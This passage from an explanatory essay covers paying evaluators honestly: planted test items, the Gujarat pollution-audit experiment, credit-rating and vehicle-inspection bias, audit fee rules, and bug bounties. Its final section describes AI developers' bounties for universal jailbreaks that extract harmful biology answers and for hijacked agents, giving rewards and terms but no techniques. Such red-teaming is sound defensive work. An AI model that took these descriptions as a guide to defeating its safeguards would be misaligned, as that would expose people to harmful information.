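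Planted faults can also make a null result informative, because they show the client how thorough the search was without the client having to watch it. Suppose the product from the earlier example, which has a 30% chance of a flaw, also contains 20 faults that the client has hidden and that are just as hard to find. If the evaluator finds 18 of them but no real flaw, the chance that a real flaw exists falls to about 4%. If the evaluator finds only 6, the chance is still about 23%.

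This calculation depends on the assumption that the real flaw is as hard to find as the planted ones. If the client plants obvious faults, an evaluator can find them all and still have almost no chance of noticing a subtle one.

### When evaluators can recognise a planted item

A worker who can spot planted items without checking the answer will check only those and approve everything else. The score looks perfect while real errors go through, and the client may take the high score as a reason to check less.

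Yin and colleagues suggest two ways to make planted errors hard to recognise. The client can alter an AI answer, which is easy on a large scale but may produce errors that look unnatural. It can also reuse past AI mistakes that people corrected. Those are realistic, but the client needs a stock of them, and workers who talk to each other could presumably learn which ones it reuses.

Companies that train AI models have a similar problem with annotators, the people they pay to say which of two AI answers is better. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) studied a contract that pays a base salary plus a bonus for doing well on questions with known answers. They concluded that these questions should have nearly certain answers and look like the rest of the work. In an experiment on Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies,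 such questions revealed annotators' behaviour better than the usual attention checks, which instruct the reader to give a particular response. An annotator can easily pass such a check and still choose at random between the AI answers.

Questions of taste rarely have nearly certain answers. If 70% of careful people prefer one answer, two careful people chosen at random agree only 58% of the time, not much more than the 50% expected from coin flips. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares checks by an expert with checks of whether annotators are consistent with themselves, and finds that self-consistency can be the better measure. But an annotator can be perfectly consistent without reading the answers, by always picking the longer one.

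Liu, Wang and colleagues also calculated how quickly the client's results approach what it could achieve if it saw quality perfectly. When pay rises in proportion to measured quality, the shortfall is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of checked items. With a pass-or-fail bonus, it is proportional to 1/√(n log n). Going from 100 checked items to 400 cuts the shortfall by 75% with proportional pay but only by about 56% with the bonus.

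### Checking the checker

Rahman also solves Ann's problem with a planted item. On some nights Ann secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob has to count the money to know which answer will earn his wage.

Suppose counting costs Bob $20 worth of effort and Ann takes money on 5% of nights. She could pay him $400 for correctly reporting a mismatch and about $21 for correctly reporting no mismatch. He would then earn an average of $40 a night if he counts and $20 if he guesses, whichever answer he gives. The extra $20 equals the cost of counting, so a slightly higher payment would make counting worthwhile. These payments follow the same formula as the best scoring rule for a rare flaw, but here Ann creates the rare event herself and so knows the answer.

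Rahman gives many examples of such tests. American airport authorities project images of bombs onto screeners' monitors and smuggle weapons through checkpoints. Internal investigators have dropped wallets full of marked money near police officers to see whether the officers hand them in. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, sometimes mixes images of known quality into the work.

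As described, the till scheme works only if nobody except Ann takes money. If a cashier steals $50 on a night when Ann took nothing, Bob loses his wage by reporting the truth. Ann needs some other way to confirm a mismatch that she didn't cause. This is less of a problem when an evaluator can demonstrate a flaw, because the demonstration proves that the flaw exists.

Someone could also tip Bob off. Rahman acknowledges that the scheme is vulnerable to collusion. A second supervisor might help in theory, but could collude with the first. Strulovici's *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (2021) analyses a chain of guardians who care only about money, where each neighbouring pair can make a private deal to avoid a punishment. In this model, monitoring fails however long the chain is, unless rewards or punishments are unlimited.

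Ann also has an incentive to lie after Bob correctly reports a mismatch, because she can keep the $400 by saying that she took nothing. Rahman's main contracts avoid this problem because they rely on her secret instructions being verifiable, as they might be if she left a sealed note with a third party each evening. In a related example, Rahman explains that a worker who also employed the monitor would have to set the monitor's trick questions, and could avoid paying the monitor's wage by not doing what the questions required.

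### Who decides whether the report was right

Scoring rules and planted items both compare the report with a known truth. If the client has no information apart from the report, Whitmeyer and Zhang call the situation hopeless, because nothing can make an honest report pay better than a made-up one.

One alternative is to compare evaluators' reports with each other, which is known as peer prediction. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) points out that this can save money when establishing the truth is expensive. But evaluators can agree perfectly by all reporting "no flaw" without looking, which is an obvious choice when flaws are rare. Adding peer prediction to spot checks, which compare some reports with the truth, may not reduce the number of checks needed. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) compared such combinations with spot checks alone. Under natural conditions,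 spot checks alone made honesty each evaluator's best choice, whatever the others did, with fewer checks than the combinations needed to make honesty the evaluators' best collective choice.

Another option is to base pay on something the client does. Baseball scouts get a bonus if a player they recommended makes the team, and recruiters get a share of the salary if the firm hires their candidate. Everyone can see who plays, even though the team's private opinion of the player can't be verified. However, Whitmeyer and Zhang note that such a contract can distort the client's decision. A team that would owe a scout $50,000 for signing a player may turn him down if he is worth only $40,000 more than the alternative.

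Sometimes no one learns whether an evaluation was correct. Keppo and Li assume that an investment firm can later see how a company it rejected performed, since a competitor may have invested in it. But a developer that cancels a product after a warning may never learn whether the warning was right. A year without an accident also doesn't prove that a null result was correct, because the flaw may still be there.

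When only the client sees the truth, the client can deny real flaws to avoid paying for them, which gives the evaluator less reason to investigate. Suppose a flaw has a 2% chance of existing, and the evaluator earns $25,000 for correctly reporting it or about $510 for a correct all-clear. An investigation that costs $500 is just worth doing if the client acknowledges every real flaw. If the evaluator expects the client to acknowledge only 60% of them, investigating adds only about $296 to expected pay, so the evaluator skips it and reports "no flaw". Because the flaw is rare, about half of the expected pay for a thorough investigation comes from one large payment, which is also the payment the client gains most by refusing. If the client would never admit that the flaw exists, every "no flaw" report counts as accurate, and the evaluator is paid only for reporting "no flaw".

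## Field evidence on auditors and raters paid by those they judge

Suppose the legal limit for soot from a factory chimney is 150 milligrams per cubic metre and the true level is 200. One auditor measures 200 but reports 140 to please the factory. Another reports 140 without taking a sample, because that figure won't cause trouble. The first report is biased and the second reflects low effort, but the regulator sees the same number in both. If neither auditor had a reason to please the factory, the first might report 200, but the second would still have no measurement.

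Backchecks can help distinguish auditors who favour their clients from auditors who don't measure. If the reported readings are lower than the backchecks on average, the auditors are probably favouring their clients. If the readings bear little relation to the backchecks, even at clean factories with nothing to hide, the auditors probably aren't measuring.

### Audits that cost less than the measurements

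In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly outside audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied this system with the state's pollution regulator in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor was supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, sample the air and waste water, and send a report to the plant and the regulator. The formal safeguards were strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to audit.

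Prices suggested that many auditors weren't taking the samples. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480 at the time) for an audit, and some people in the trade said 10,000 could buy one. Doing the work properly at a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000.

To check the auditors' reports, the researchers sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat the measurements at some of these plants without warning. The auditors had reported that 93% of the plants met the limit for soot, including 73% with readings between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The engineers found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 56% of the engineers' readings complied with the law, while the auditors reported another 29% as compliant.

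The engineers' readings ruled out the possibility that plants clustered just below the limit because each cleaned up only as much as the law required. They also included more very low readings than the auditors had reported. A plant that emits 50 milligrams gains nothing from a report of 140, so auditors' wish to flatter clients can't explain those cases. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than taking and documenting a sample. The old system therefore probably led to low effort as well as bias. The backchecks measured the bias directly, but the evidence of low effort is indirect, based on the prices and the distribution of the false readings.

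### Four changes at once

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a reformed system for the 2009 and 2010 audits and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees ($900) per plant from a central pool and nothing from the plant. This was enough to cover the average cost of the work and leave a small margin.
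- Engineers from the independent colleges backchecked 20% of the readings, typically within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the engineers would repeat. The colleges audited a different class of plant, so they weren't competing for the same clients.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

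Auditors in the reformed system were 23 percentage points less likely to report compliance falsely, a fall of about 80%. The reform also removed nearly 70% of the average gap between reported and true pollution. Some false reporting continued, with auditors putting 39% of soot readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the engineers' measurements.

Several firms audited plants in both the reformed system and the old one, 15 of them in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at a plant in the reformed system than at an ordinary plant. Firms that invented readings for some clients were evidently able to produce real ones, so the difference between the systems can't be due only to better auditors joining the reformed one.

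About six months after the last audits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with reformed audits than at the comparison plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of the result. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

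The dirtiest plants made almost all of the pollution cuts, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this, since a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in under 10% of cases when a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, compared with over 70% when it was more than ten times the limit.

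More frequent inspection alone achieved less. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report for one of the study's funders, also describes a second experiment that roughly doubled government inspections, from two a year to four. Inspectors cited more plants for violations, but pollution didn't fall significantly in the preliminary results. Duflo and colleagues think this was because an inspection was still several steps away from a penalty.

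The audit reform cost about $1,300 per plant, including the plants' own spending on cleaner equipment, and Duflo and colleagues put the benefits of lower pollution at about $7,300. They call these figures tentative because they depend on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does. The experiment also lasted only two years. Over a longer period, auditors might get to know the engineers who checked them and start to collude with them.

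### What the accuracy bonus added

The researchers introduced the four parts together, so the experiment can't show how much of the 80% fall came from any one of them. It covered only 473 plants, too few to test each part separately.

The parts probably depend on each other. An auditor with a higher fee and no backchecks could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. Backchecks would do less if plants still chose their auditors, because plants would keep hiring auditors known to be lenient. And an auditor assigned at random but paid 24,000 rupees couldn't afford to take the samples.

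The bonus was the only part of the reform that started later, so its timing offers some evidence of its effect. During the first year, reported pollution in the reformed system fell from season to season, probably because plants were becoming cleaner. When the bonus began at the start of the second year, reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation before falling again. Reports under the old system hardly changed. Plants in one group are unlikely to have become dirtier overnight, so the auditors had probably become more willing to report what they found.

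But every auditor in the reformed system became eligible for the bonus at the same time, and other things changed too. The researchers applied the formula to each auditor's first-year readings to show how it worked, so auditors learned how accurate they had been as well as how much accuracy would pay. The researchers also reassigned auditors each year, and the number of firms in the reformed system rose from 18 to 27. Finally, the jump is in reported pollution levels. The researchers couldn't compare the two groups' accuracy before and after the bonus because nobody was backchecking the comparison group at that point. Offering the bonus to a random half of the auditors would have isolated its effect more clearly.

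The sums also suggest that the bonus alone didn't make auditors report accurately. The researchers estimate that taking the samples cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant than inventing the numbers. The most accurate auditors were paid 17,500 rupees more than the least accurate, so an auditor who cared only about that year's income would still have done better by inventing the numbers. The risk of losing future work or a certificate presumably offset some of the difference.

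The formula also had a weakness. It averaged the differences between the auditor's readings and the backchecks over nine pollutants, so a reading that was too high could cancel out one that was too low. This matters little when nearly all errors favour the plant, but it would matter more if auditors learned to overstate a harmless pollutant to offset understating a costly one. The scoring rules in the previous section avoid this by penalising errors in both directions.

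### When bond issuers began to pay for ratings

Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay, have moved away from the arrangement tested in Gujarat. They used to sell ratings to investors and later began to charge the companies that issue the bonds. Moody's switched in 1970 and S&P in July 1974, so for four years Moody's charged issuers while S&P, its main rival, charged investors.

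*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P began charging issuers, its ratings were lower than Moody's. Afterwards they rose until the difference disappeared. A change in the economy would have affected both agencies, so it can't easily explain why the gap between them closed.

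S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to raising one bond in five by a full category. They rose only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the increase lowered the issuer's interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point, saving the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974, or over $222,000 in 2010 dollars.

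When companies pay for their own ratings, the ratings may rise because the agency has better information rather than because it is biased. Suppose an agency that sees only published accounts gives ten companies the same cautious rating. If two of them then hire the agency and show it confidential plans that justify a better rating, the average rises and the ratings become more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) interprets the 1970s evidence this way. After agencies switched to charging issuers, their default predictions became more accurate and earlier relative to those of agencies that charged investors. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher profits.

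Both findings can be true, because an agency could learn more from its clients and also favour them. The effect on accuracy would depend on which effect was larger. Jiang and colleagues measured how high the ratings were, and the 2014 study measured how well ratings predicted what happened next. Neither study observed how much work the analysts did.

### Downgrades that cost the client money

A better test of bias uses something that matters to the client but has no bearing on whether it can repay. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) uses loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating. In 2005, for example, Disney arranged to borrow up to $2.25 billion on such terms. A downgrade by S&P from A+ to A would leave the interest rate unchanged, but a further downgrade to A− would add up to $225,000 a year to Disney's payments. The borrower and its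 bank fix these steps when they sign the loan, so an impartial agency should ignore them when it later reassesses the borrower's risk.

Rating agencies were less likely to downgrade a client when the downgrade would have cost it more. When that cost was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a downgrade in a given quarter was 0.67 percentage points lower, a fall of 26% from roughly 2.6% to 1.9%. Agencies were also slower to make costlier downgrades. The effect was stronger when an agency's own rating determined the client's interest rate, particularly for clients that could bring the agency more profit.

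Low effort doesn't easily explain this pattern. An agency that neglected its clients would miss some downgrades, but it would have no reason to miss the expensive ones more often. Companies that stood to lose more might have hidden bad news from the agencies, so Herpfer and Maturana also looked at a sharp fall in commodity prices, which was visibly hurting certain borrowers. The agencies were still less likely to downgrade clients for whom a downgrade would be costly.

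S&P and Moody's later settled with the US government over inflated ratings that had contributed to the 2008 financial crisis, and both renewed their commitment to quality. Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the link between cost and downgrades weakened after the settlements. The link was largely stable from 2001 to 2016.

Some users of the ratings seem to allow for the bias. The banks that made the loans charged interest margins about 6% higher when the average cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher. Investors who later bought the loans demanded much less compensation, and the banks were more likely to sell these loans than other loans.

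Charging investors again wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because a fund that already owns a bond gains from a high rating, while one that hopes to buy it cheaply gains from a low rating. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which participants' ratings leaned towards their client's position, though less so when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas, 2023) argues that removing the incentive to inflate ratings wouldn't be enough to make them accurate. An agency that no longer has to please anyone may also have little reason to work hard.

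### Inspectors who need drivers to come back

In New York, private garages test vehicle emissions for a price set by the state, which is the same whether the vehicle passes or fails. It is about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere. The driver usually wants a pass, and a false pass mostly harms the people who breathe the exhaust.

A garage can lose money by failing a car, even when the inspection price is fixed. Hubbard (2001), in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, found that drivers in California were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed them than to one that had failed them. Drivers also seem to hear about other drivers' results. According to *Consumer Beliefs and Buyer and Seller Behavior in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, an independent garage that fails one more car a month over the long run loses an average of 5.6 inspections a month.

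Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 New York facilities from 2007 to 2010. Drivers who failed were 11% less likely to come back the following year. Losing a customer could cost a garage far more than the price of a test, because most garages also sold repairs, and service and repairs for a 2006 Jeep came to over $2,200 a year. Inspectors mostly earned hourly wages, so the incentive to be lenient came from the garage's interest in keeping customers rather than from the inspector's own pay.

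Garages have more reason to be lenient when drivers can easily go elsewhere. Bennett and colleagues found that each additional competitor within a fifth of a mile raised a garage's pass rate by just under 0.1 percentage points. With an average pass rate of 93%, that meant about one in a hundred cars that would have failed now passed. Nearby competitors had no such effect at facilities that test only their own fleets, such as police cars, and so have no customers to lose. This makes it less likely that some other feature of crowded areas was responsible.

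An additional competitor makes little difference to a vehicle inspection station that already has several. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, studied Chile, where a single company often runs all the stations in a town. Between 2015 and 2024, the government let an additional company into 13 local markets. Using data on more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old, they compared how the same cars fared at the same stations before and after a competitor arrived.

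In markets where a competing inspection station opened, a car's chance of passing the whole inspection rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for the emissions test alone rose from 90% to about 95%, so the failure rate fell by about half. The rise began around six months before the competitor opened, which suggests that existing stations were building a reputation for easy passes. It was largest where there had previously been only one company. Fine-particle air pollution in the markets with a new competitor rose by about 20%.

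Chilean car inspection stations can't sell repairs or do any other business, and they charge the price they bid to win the concession. State officials also make unannounced visits every week. So neither a bonus for passing cars nor a side business can explain the leniency. The prospect of losing the next inspection to a rival was apparently enough to cause it.

Inspections also became 26% quicker after a competitor arrived, but Barahona and colleagues couldn't tell whether the stations had become more efficient or less careful. Their main results are pass rates, which don't distinguish an inspector who ignores a bad reading from one who never takes a proper reading. Pierce and Snyder found signs of deliberate manipulation in the United States (*Discretion and manipulation by experts*). When a state tightened its emissions limits, over half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately,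 which is too sudden for ordinary repairs to be a likely explanation.

Barahona and colleagues recommend auctioning each market to a single company. If that isn't possible, the government could assign drivers to stations and charge them for switching. Like random assignment in Gujarat, both policies stop clients from choosing the most lenient evaluator. A single company might treat drivers badly, but the researchers found no sign that competition had improved service, apart from the shorter inspections.

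### Factory audits for foreign buyers

Clothing brands and other companies that buy from factories abroad often require audits of working conditions. Sometimes the buyer pays for the audit and sometimes the factory does. Short, Toffel and Hugill, in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid.

Who paid for each audit wasn't randomly assigned, so factories with better conditions may have been more willing to pay for one themselves. And without backchecks, we can't tell from the number of reported violations whether auditors kept quiet about problems or didn't look for them. Short and colleagues' other findings suggest that both happen. Auditors reported fewer violations when they had visited the factory before, which may reflect friendlier relations, and when the team had less training or experience,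 probably because they missed some.

### Why accountants may not charge for results

Accountants have long recognised the danger of paying an auditor for a particular conclusion. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the main US professional body, prohibits contingent fees for audits. So does the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies. Both define a fee as contingent if the client owes it only when the accountant reaches a specified finding or result, or if its amount otherwise depends on the finding or result.

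The bans also stop an accountant who audits a company's financial statements from accepting a contingent fee from that company for other work. Suppose an audit firm also advised a client on tax and took 20% of whatever the client saved. If the audit turned up an error that had overstated the savings, correcting it would reduce the firm's own fee. A fixed fee for the same advice would avoid that particular conflict.

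Unless a rule prevents it, a client can buy the report it wants by making payment depend on the report's contents, as plants in Gujarat could. Credit rating agencies faced a similar problem when an issuer could ask several of them for an opinion and choose the most favourable. Duflo and colleagues note that in 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the agencies that required issuers to pay for ratings upfront.

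But the bans leave other incentives in place, most importantly the prospect of renewal. Suppose a firm earns a profit of $200,000 a year from an audit and expects to keep the client for five more years. If a critical report makes the client 20 percentage points more likely to leave, the report costs the firm $200,000 on average. That gives the firm the same incentive as a $200,000 bonus for a favourable report, yet the fee is fixed and breaks no rule. The testing stations in New York and Chile were in this position, since they charged the same for a pass as for a fail.

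Fixed-fee consulting can also give an auditor a reason to please the client. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricts the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit. It deals less directly with the auditor's incentive to have its contract renewed. Three former heads of the US securities regulator testified in favour of requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress didn't adopt the idea.

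A ban on contingent fees doesn't stop clients from bargaining the fixed fee down. A firm paid $100,000 for an audit that would cost $150,000 to do properly has a reason to cut corners, even if it doesn't want to please the client. Gujarat's old system had this problem, and randomly assigning auditors at the old price wouldn't have solved it.

### The case for some contingent fees

Holmstrom's informativeness principle implies that an auditor's pay should depend on any available evidence of how carefully the auditor worked. A flat ban on outcome-linked pay rules out payments that would corrupt the report, but it also rules out using that evidence to set pay.

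One possibility is to pay auditors more for bad news. In the renewal example, a critical report costs the firm $200,000 in expected future profit. A $200,000 bonus for uncovering a serious error in the accounts would cancel that out. The client is unlikely to offer such a bonus, so a regulator or stock exchange would probably have to pay it. Whoever pays it would have to require proof that the error was serious, because otherwise the auditor could earn the bonus by exaggerating small errors.

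The other option is to pay for accuracy, as Gujarat did in the second year. This favours neither a good nor a bad report, so it avoids the main danger the bans address. But the fee still depends on a result, so it might count as a contingent fee under the accountants' broad definition. Both bodies exempt fees that courts or other public authorities set, but the PCAOB does so only if the fee doesn't depend on a finding or result.

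Accuracy is also harder to check in accounts than in waste water. A client could hold back $100,000 of the fee for three years and pay it only if the accounts needed no correction. But the client usually decides whether to publish a correction, and might publish one partly to save the money. More likely, neither side would want a correction, because it would embarrass the client, and an auditor still working for the company would lose $100,000 by admitting it had missed the error.

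A regulator could instead choose a second firm and a random sample of companies for it to re-audit. This would work like the backchecks in Gujarat but would cost much more, because the second firm would have to become familiar with each company's books. Duflo and colleagues raise the same difficulty about assigning auditors at random, and suggest assignments longer than a year where auditors need time to get to know a client.

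## Bug bounties, where the payer decides which flaws count

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders, known as bug hunters, for reporting security flaws. Bug hunters have no reason to flatter the company, because they earn nothing for reporting that all is well. Their position is closer to the dairy farmer's, since the company that pays them also judges what their work was worth.

A hunter who finds a flaw writes up how to reproduce it and sends the report to the company. The company checks that the flaw is real, within the programme's scope and not already reported. It then grades the severity, which determines the reward. Google, for example, publishes a table of maximum rewards, but its own reviewers set the final amount (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025, *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*). The company therefore measures the outcome it is paying for. By the time it decides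 whether to pay, it already has the information it needs to fix the flaw.

Suppose a week of searching gives a hunter a 20% chance of finding a flaw that pays $5,000 under the published table. The week is worth $1,000 on average. If the hunter expects the company to dismiss 30% of valid finds as duplicates and to downgrade half of the rest to a $1,000 reward, the week is worth only $420. A hunter who could earn $600 elsewhere that week would search in the first case but not in the second.

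The company does have reason to be fair, because it wants to hear about the next flaw and a hunter who feels cheated may take it elsewhere.

### How hunters respond to larger rewards

Sridhar and Ng estimated the effect of bounty size in *Hacking for good* (2021), using data from HackerOne, a platform that runs bounty programmes for other organisations and where Ng worked. They used over 3,800 monthly observations from August 2014 to January 2020, covering more than 50,000 valid reports. A 1% larger average bounty was associated with only 0.1% to 0.2% more valid reports. For a typical programme, which received four valid reports a month, doubling the bounty would bring in about half a report more per month.

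Sridhar and Ng conclude that hunters care largely about things other than money, such as experience and reputation. But their data didn't include the severity of each flaw, so if higher pay led hunters to find five critical flaws instead of ten trivial ones, the programme would seem to have got worse. They think their estimate of the effect of pay is probably too low for this reason.

Google's data do include severity. In July 2024, Google raised the maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010 and left the lowest tier unchanged. Wang and colleagues, most of them at Google, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it, using 957 bugs from 487 hunters. The last column of the table shows the percentage rise in bugs for each 1% rise in the average reward Google paid.

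| Type of bug | Per month before | Per month after | Response to a 1% rise in pay (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 0.21% (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 0.24% (0.08 to 0.58) |
| Exceptionally good report | 1.5 | 4.7 | 1.34% (0.36 to 5.39) |
| Most sensitive systems | about 0.3 | about 3.3 | 7.24% (2.20 to 32.44) |

The overall response is close to what Sridhar and Ng found, but the number of bugs found in the most sensitive systems rose about tenfold. The number of bugs didn't change significantly in two Google programmes that had kept their reward tables the same. The higher rewards didn't bring in more newcomers each month, but a few of the newcomers were unusually productive, and existing hunters turned to more valuable targets. Hunters seem to have shifted some of that effort from the second-lowest tier, whose share of all bugs fell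 by about half.

The intervals are wide because the most valuable bugs are rare, and Wang and colleagues warn that something other than the rewards could have contributed. Google's reviewers also assigned the labels for severity and report quality. If they became more willing to call a report exceptional after rewards rose, some of the apparent improvement would be due to more generous grading. The data cover only the bugs hunters found, so they don't show how many hours hunters spent on searches that found nothing.

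### Disputes over severity and duplicates

In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked 56 hunters to list what mattered to them, had 159 rate the items, and interviewed 24. The top-rated challenge was slow replies or none. Dissatisfaction with the company's response, such as a lower severity grade or reward than the hunter expected, ranked second. Unclear scope ranked third and duplicate reports fifth.

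Sixteen of the 24 bug hunters Akgul and colleagues interviewed recalled disagreeing with a company's evaluation. Some blamed companies for not reading reports carefully or not understanding them, and five suspected that companies trick hunters to avoid paying. One described a pattern in which the company asks for more information, fixes the flaw, lowers its severity and then stops replying. The researchers could not check these accounts against the companies' records. They also surveyed active hunters, so people who had given up in frustration are probably missing.

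The suspicion affects effort even when it is wrong, as it did for the Vietnamese dairy farmers. Two interviewees said they sometimes don't report a possible flaw because they expect an argument about scope. When that happens, the company doesn't learn about a possible flaw that someone has already found.

A company's claim that a report is a duplicate is especially hard for a hunter to verify, because only the company can see the earlier report. Four interviewees said being added to the original report reassured them that the company wasn't lying. Six linked duplicates to companies that take too long to fix known flaws. If five people report the same flaw before a slow company fixes it, and the company pays only one of them, a correct report earns a fifth of the reward on average.

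A company can also count its own plans as prior knowledge. In the May 2026 rules for its public security bounty, Anthropic said it was working on a broad fix for one class of flaw in Claude Code, its programming tool. It still welcomed reports of these flaws, but warned that it would probably close a report as a duplicate if the fix would cover the flaw. Anthropic would gain little by paying for flaws it was already removing, but a hunter can't tell in advance which flaws the fix will cover.

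### A flood of machine-written reports

Hunters, unlike the company, are tempted to make a flaw sound worse than it is, and AI tools have made this much easier. The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data that began offering bounties in 2019. By July 2025 it had paid over $90,000 for 81 real flaws, or about $1,100 each, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), a post by its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. But Stenberg called about 20% of that year's submissions AI slop, and only about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities.

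Stenberg told Computer Weekly (*Vulnerability reports*, 2026) that more than 15% of reports had been genuine in earlier years, and the number of reports doubled in 2025. If each report takes $200 worth of a developer's time to check, the project spends about $1,300 on checking for every real flaw when 15% of reports are genuine, and $4,000 when 5% are. The higher figure is several times the average bounty.

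Stenberg tried several remedies before ending the bounty in January 2026. According to LWN, a form asking whether the reporter had used AI worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little. In a post quoted by LWN, Stenberg complained that reporters would twist whatever they found into a critical vulnerability and go to extreme lengths to argue for it.

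Much larger organisations have had the same trouble. On 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source software programme until at least early 2027. It blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", according to ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026). Keverenge (2026) notes in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* that Google had already complained in March about reports of imaginary or unimportant bugs.

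AI also finds plenty of real flaws. Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in its March 2026 monthly update and 966 in September's, and TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026) links the rise to new AI models. A company that rejected every AI-written report would therefore miss real flaws. Anthropic's security bounty requires a working demonstration of every flaw, and the company can at its discretion close AI-written reports that are false or merely theoretical.

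A deposit would discourage weak reports without relying as much on discretion. A machine-written report that costs $1 to produce and has a 1% chance of earning $1,000 is worth sending, but not if the sender also loses a $20 deposit when it is rejected. The deposit would hardly matter to a careful hunter with a 50% chance. But if the company kept forfeited deposits, it would gain even more from rejecting valid reports, so the money would have to go to someone else.

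### What AI developers pay for

Anthropic and OpenAI run bounties for safety flaws in their models as well as for ordinary security flaws. Two of the programmes cover universal jailbreaks, which work on many different questions. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) gives accepted applicants free access to a model for testing, along with a set of harmful biological questions that the model's safeguards should block. OpenAI (2026) turned a similar biology bounty into an ongoing private programme in July.

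In March OpenAI (2026) also opened a safety bounty to the public, mainly for flaws in agents, which are AI products that act on a user's behalf. The top reward is $7,500, according to Quinn, a technology journalist.

| Programme | What it covers | Top reward | How the company decides | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | New universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed, harmful information | $35,000 | Sliding scale under an internal rubric | Non-disclosure agreement that covers even fixed flaws |
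| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a preset challenge | $50,000 | Partial successes paid at its discretion | Non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI, public safety | Hijacked agents, leaks of company information, weaknesses in account controls | $7,500 | Hijacking must work at least half the time; some other flaws judged case by case | No terms in the announcement |

Rewards for jailbreaks have risen. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 in an early round and up to $25,000 in a later one (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). OpenAI's top jailbreak prize was $25,000 until July 2026. Security flaws can still earn far more. OpenAI now pays up to $172,000, including bonuses, for exceptional critical ones (Pogorelec 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). A hunter who can find both kinds of flaw has a financial reason to look for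 security flaws, unless safety flaws are much easier to find.

The rules differ in how much they leave to judgement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the full prize to the first person to get answers to all five test questions with a single prompt. That target is fairly clear, although someone still had to judge the answers. Anthropic pays according to how detailed and accurate the harmful answers are, "based on our sole criteria and discretion". Its sliding scale can reward partial success that a pass-or-fail test would miss, but participants can't see the rubric, so their pay is harder to predict.

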